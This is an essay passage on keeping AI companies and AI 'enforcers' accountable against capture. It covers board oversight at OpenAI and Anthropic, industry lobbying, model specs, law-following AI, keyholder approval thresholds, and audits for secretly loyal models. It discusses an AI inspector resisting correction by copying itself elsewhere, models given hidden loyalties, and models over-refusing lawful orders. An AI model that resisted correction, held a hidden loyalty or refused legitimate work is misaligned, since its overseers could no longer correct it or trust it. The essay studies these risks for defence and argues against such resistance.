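Some AI companies have set up guardians over themselves. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it created a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI that benefits humanity, rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

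OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but it could not enforce the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

The employees had a financial interest in the outcome, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have sincerely thought the board was wrong, and it had told them very little about its reasons. Whatever their motives, Altman was protected from his own overseers by the same dependence on other people that hindered Yoon. That dependence helps whoever the staff believe in, who may not be the guardian. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's work, a walkout would have less effect, and whoever controlled the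 computers might win.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation's board chooses its own new members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the foundation. They negotiated these terms and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them, which is stronger outside supervision than the old board had. But the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members at the start, so on most questions the foundation's directors would be checking their own decisions.

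Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors at first and a majority over time. They appointed their first director in 2024 and a second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, in 2025. The trust does not run the company, and its influence depends on directors who might disagree with it once in office.

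Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not judge the trust because Anthropic had not published the details, including how large that majority must be. Anthropic calls the provision a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. It could protect the company from misguided trustees, but investors could also use it to remove trustees who were doing their job. OpenAI's experience suggests that the formal threshold may not be the main weakness, since a revolt by staff and investors could defeat the trustees before any shareholder vote.

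Neither body offers much protection against a government. Anthropic's trustees can help choose the directors who decide whether to accept the Pentagon's terms, but they had no power to keep Fable available.

### Industry influence on AI rules

AI companies also try to influence the people who regulate them. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this happens. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, which is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

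These numbers count the experts' worries, and a channel that many of them mention may still have little effect. The interviews also can't meet the Carpenter and Moss test, because they don't compare actual rules with a stated idea of the public interest. The interviews are more useful as a list of places to look for capture.

California provides better evidence, because companies took public positions on particular bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure and had Anthropic's support. The companies probably helped weaken the rules but did not prevent regulation altogether. Newsom also had his own reasons, and some academics and start-ups opposed the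 first bill as well.

The industry has since put much more money into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This split makes it harder for the industry to capture a regulator as a bloc, but a company can still benefit from strict rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Amazon's reported role in the withdrawal of Fable doesn't fit neatly into either pattern, because Amazon develops competing models and is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

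In Stigler's theory, the industry wins over the regulator. In 2026, much of the pressure in Washington came instead from the government and was directed at the companies. These two kinds of influence can reinforce each other. A company that needs approval for its next model has a reason to give officials the obedient systems they want, and officials who depend on those systems have a reason to be lenient with the company.

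## Ways to keep AI enforcers answerable

Colonel Kim Moon-sang would not let the president's helicopters into Seoul, and the Janissaries would not accept Selim III's new army. In both cases, armed guardians disobeyed a ruler because they objected to what he was doing. The designers of an AI enforcer must decide whether it may do the same. An enforcer that always obeys will serve whoever commands it, including a captor, but allowing it to refuse makes it a guardian with its own judgement, and somebody then has to guard against its mistakes.

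Part of the difficulty goes away if an AI enforcer may refuse orders but may not resist correction. Suppose an official tells an AI inspector to ignore violations at factories owned by the president's donors. The inspector could refuse to write the false reports but still let its controller switch it off or retrain it. If it could also resist, for instance by copying itself to another computer, it might go on protecting the factories' neighbours from a corrupt official, but nobody could repair it if its training had gone wrong. An enforcer that refuses without resisting therefore seems the better choice.

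This kind of refusal only delays a captor who controls the AI's training, because they can retrain it to comply, but the delay can matter. Kim's refusals delayed the soldiers by 40 minutes. Retraining a model would probably take longer, and other people might notice.

Mistaken refusals are a bigger practical problem. Suppose an enforcer receives 100,000 orders and only one is unlawful. If it refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 0.1% of lawful ones, it will almost certainly refuse the unlawful one, along with about 100 lawful ones. Officials who see 100 mistaken refusals will want a quick way to override them, and will probably use it on the correct refusal too. An agency could require somebody outside the chain of command to approve each override, but this would also slow down lawful work.

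### What the companies' rules require

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Microsoft released a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026, under the principle that "People matter more than AI" (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown. The code ranks above the policies of "operators", the organisations that build products on a model, and those policies rank above users' preferences (Hennis, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, 2026).

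A model must fail at its task if succeeding would seriously violate the code, so the code doesn't demand pure obedience. An agency that used a Microsoft model would be an operator, and operators may not order the model to hide information from human auditors. A factory could not properly give the model orders by slipping instructions into the documents it submits, because text in files carries no authority by default. But putting human control first doesn't settle which humans should have it, and if a faction has taken over the agency, the agency's officials are still the operators.

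Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft code in September. It asked for six weeks of public comment and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on 29 October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its approach. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". Under a new principle, models are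 to cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

Capture makes those aims conflict, because the intent of the agency's new head differs from the public's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Capture would usually be a difficult case, since the improper orders come through official channels.

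In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic argues, much as Hume did, that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply, and whether the people involved are acting openly. But Claude should not resist if Anthropic decides to retrain it or shut it down.

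This rule in Anthropic's constitution comes closest to an enforcer that refuses without resisting. But Anthropic could drop the rule when it trains its next model. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, so a model built for a government agency might follow different rules.

### Obeying the law instead of the boss

A company that decides which orders its models refuse has a lot of power over the governments that use them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, should obey human laws instead of doing whatever their users want. The earlier *Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-following AI as one that obeys the law whether or not the person it works for wants it to. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025),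 O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with official power.

The proposal would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, so they could break the law but would not gain a person's rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of certain Spanish entities that lack legal personality. It also examines whether developers can build legal compliance into a model at all. If they can, the standard is attractive because legislators rather than companies would write most of the rules. An enforcer of this kind should have refused Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, since the constitution plainly gave them the right to vote.

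Venezuela is a harder test. Suppose that an AI system had been in charge of deciding whose orders the police should follow in 2024, when the captured supreme tribunal certified Maduro's disputed election victory. Its designers could have told it to do one of several things:

- **Follow the highest court.** The system obeys Maduro, and whoever captures the court captures the system too.
- **Judge the court for itself.** The system may correctly conclude that the ruling is a sham, but it has then taken over the job of deciding which rulings count, as Poland's government did after PiS lost power.
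- **Follow the law as it stood on a fixed date.** If the date is before Chávez packed the tribunal in 2004, the system ignores the packing. It also ignores every honest reform since then, and a captor who builds the system will choose a date that suits him.
- **Refuse a short list of acts whatever any court rules.** The list might include falsifying a vote count or stopping a legislature from meeting.

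A short list of acts the system must refuse seems best, because outsiders can check in advance whether it will refuse them, and applying the list takes little judgement. But a patient captor can avoid everything on the list. Fidesz took control of Hungary's Constitutional Court lawfully, and a law-following system would have helped. Such rules therefore work better against a sudden seizure of power, when the captor has no time to change the law, than against a slow one. Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, but adds that some steps towards a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal.

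Current models may be inclined to defer to a captured court. *Blind Refusal*, from Philosophy of Computing, tested 18 models on 1,290 requests for help evading rules that might be unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models overwhelmingly refused, even when the authority behind the rule had no valid claim to obedience. They often suggested official channels instead, which a captor controls. But the study covers only requests to evade rules, and a cautious model might also refuse to help officials enforce them.

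### Five keyholders

A company's rules and a legal standard both last only until somebody retrains the model, so it matters who can do that. One option is to divide the power. Suppose five keyholders control the enforcer, and nobody can change its training or its standing instructions unless three of them approve. If each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of serving a captor, the chance that at least three do is

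10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keyholders serve the captor. Requiring more approvals makes a bad change less likely but a repair easier to block:

| Approvals needed | Chance that captured keyholders can force a bad change | Chance that they can block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
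| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five keyholders must approve a change, a captor has to capture all five to make a bad change but only one to block a repair. Entrenchment has the same trade-off. Because an AI enforcer may start with the wrong goals, a 41% chance of being unable to fix it is far too high.

Founders could set different thresholds for different decisions. They might require four of the five keyholders to approve a new version, but only two to restore an earlier version that all five once approved. Two captured keyholders could then undo an improvement, but they could not install a new version.

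These figures depend on the keyholders being independent. If the same party appoints all five, a captor may win them all together, and the chance of a captured majority is then 10%, the same as with one keyholder. Even a one-in-five chance that they all share the same fate raises the chance of a captured majority from 0.9% to 2.7%. Hungary's parliament could have filled all five posts after 2010, and Iran's circle shows that dividing appointments among different bodies doesn't help much if those bodies choose one another's members. It would be better to let the opposition, the courts and perhaps an outside professional body each choose a keyholder.

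Keyholders can also fail together without anyone capturing them. Few of them will be able to tell what an update does to a model, so they will rely on engineers to explain it. If all five read the same summary, a captor can mislead them all by winning over only the person who writes it. Each keyholder therefore needs separate technical advice, which is expensive.

The 0.9% is also misleading for a safeguard meant to last for centuries, because it is the chance at any one moment. If each keyholder has the same rates as the ordinary guardian in the earlier model, a 1% yearly chance of capture and a 10% yearly chance of repair, captors would gain a majority of the five about once every five or six centuries. One such period could end the safeguard if they used it to give the enforcer new goals and abolish the keyholders.

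Someone with access to the computers might also bypass the keyholders. Forethought recommends splitting development between separate teams, having several people review all the code, and taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and almost any change to the file would change the code. If each keyholder stores a copy of the fingerprint, any of them can check that the model in use is the one they approved. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved model was sound.

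### Several suppliers

Keyholders cannot protect the public from a model that was already disloyal when they received it. Forethought therefore recommends that armies obtain AI from several independent companies. This mainly addresses the danger that someone inside a company has given its model a secret loyalty.

The risk of a coup depends heavily on how the army combines its AI systems. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each has an independent 10% chance of selling a secretly disloyal system. If all three systems must agree before a weapon can fire, the chance that all three are disloyal is 0.1%. If each system instead controls a third of the weapons, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 27%, and a third of the weapons may be enough for a coup. Requiring agreement is safer against coups, but it slows the army down, and any one faulty system can stop the army from defending the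 country.

Forethought also warns that the suppliers may not be independent if they all use the same company's AI to help build their systems. An army would have to ask each supplier which models it used in development and find a way to check the answers.

The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers. After its dispute with Anthropic, it began moving the company's classified work to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *The Brief That Wrote Itself*. Forethought recommends that different companies' systems check one another, which buying from several companies doesn't ensure. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company but, as the dispute showed, also makes it easier for the government to drop a company that refuses improper orders. To guard against both dangers, a legislature would have to set minimum limits that apply to every supplier.

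### Audits for secret loyalties

An auditor who checks a model for secret loyalties could protect its users even if they have only one supplier. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced the data and the history of changes to that code. In a contest that Marks and colleagues ran, only the team without such access failed to find a model's hidden goal.

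Companies dislike giving outsiders this much access because it exposes trade secrets and the logs could become evidence in a lawsuit. Even so, Anthropic examines its own models for hidden goals before releasing them, and in 2025 it and OpenAI tested each other's models for misbehaviour, though only from the outside, without the other's training data. An internal audit is also weakest against the chief executive, the person Forethought worries about most, who can decide what the auditors see.

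If the company chooses and pays its auditors, they have the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment and payment from a common fund should help here too. A regulator could also check the auditors with a planted test, which is in effect what Marks and colleagues' contest was. It could train some models to have a secret loyalty, mix them with clean ones, and see which auditors tell them apart. This would not prove that the auditors could find a loyalty hidden by a more skilful team, so the planted loyalties would have to become harder to find over time.

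### Published instructions

Companies have made the most progress on publishing the rules their models should follow. Forethought recommends this because it makes it harder to build a model that is openly loyal to a leader. An instruction to put the president's orders above the law would cause a scandal in a public document. However, publication doesn't prevent secret loyalties, because nobody would include them in the published rules.

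The AI systems most likely to matter in a coup are also the ones whose rules are hardest to publish. Forethought accepts that armies and AI companies may need to keep some instructions secret, and suggests showing the full text to several outside bodies and a censored version to the public. It would have independent auditors decide whether a passage was cut to protect national security or to hide something improper.

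Publication also helps the firms a regulator oversees. If an agency publishes the exact threshold at which its AI inspector flags a factory, every owner will know how much he can get away with. Insiders could exploit the same knowledge, as Peterson's model predicts. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing its principles and its ranking of whose orders take precedence, while keeping the thresholds secret until after each inspection.

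Published rules are useful only if outsiders can check whether the system follows them. Outsiders could test it with invented cases, but they would need access to the same system the agency uses. Forethought suggests that a system could also report misuse by alerting independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. Such alerts would be harder to suppress than a report by a single employee. But some would be false alarms, and anyone trying to capture the agency would also try to control the bodies that receive them.

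### Wider access

Sharing the most capable models addresses a different danger, that one small group has far better AI than everyone else. Forethought would usually give many people access to models that are good at political strategy, and would give models that are good at hacking first to people who defend critical systems. Models that can design weapons would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing their use. Wider sharing leaves less power with whoever controls a model, but it gives terrorists and hostile states more chances to misuse it.

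Companies already sell many of their models to the public, though the US government has begun to influence who gets them first. Forethought proposes giving early access to representatives of all the main political parties. An opposition party that did not receive a model would have good reason to complain, so this rule would partly enforce itself. But a party can complain only about a model it knows exists, so the proposal also needs companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

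Access could help with ordinary regulators too. After each inspection, the agency could give a public-interest group the file and a copy of the AI system that judged it. The group could then rerun the case with a different owner's name and see whether the result changed. This would be much cheaper than the re-checks in Gujarat, but it would not reveal whether a factory had submitted false readings. Factories would also want a copy, and could use it to practise writing files that pass.

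A leader who wants to seize power may simply remove these protections first. Forethought accepts this, but argues that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable protections could prevent some attempts. It also argues that because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support protections now. That reasoning should appeal to a party that expects to lose the next election, but is less likely to persuade a president who already controls the army's AI.
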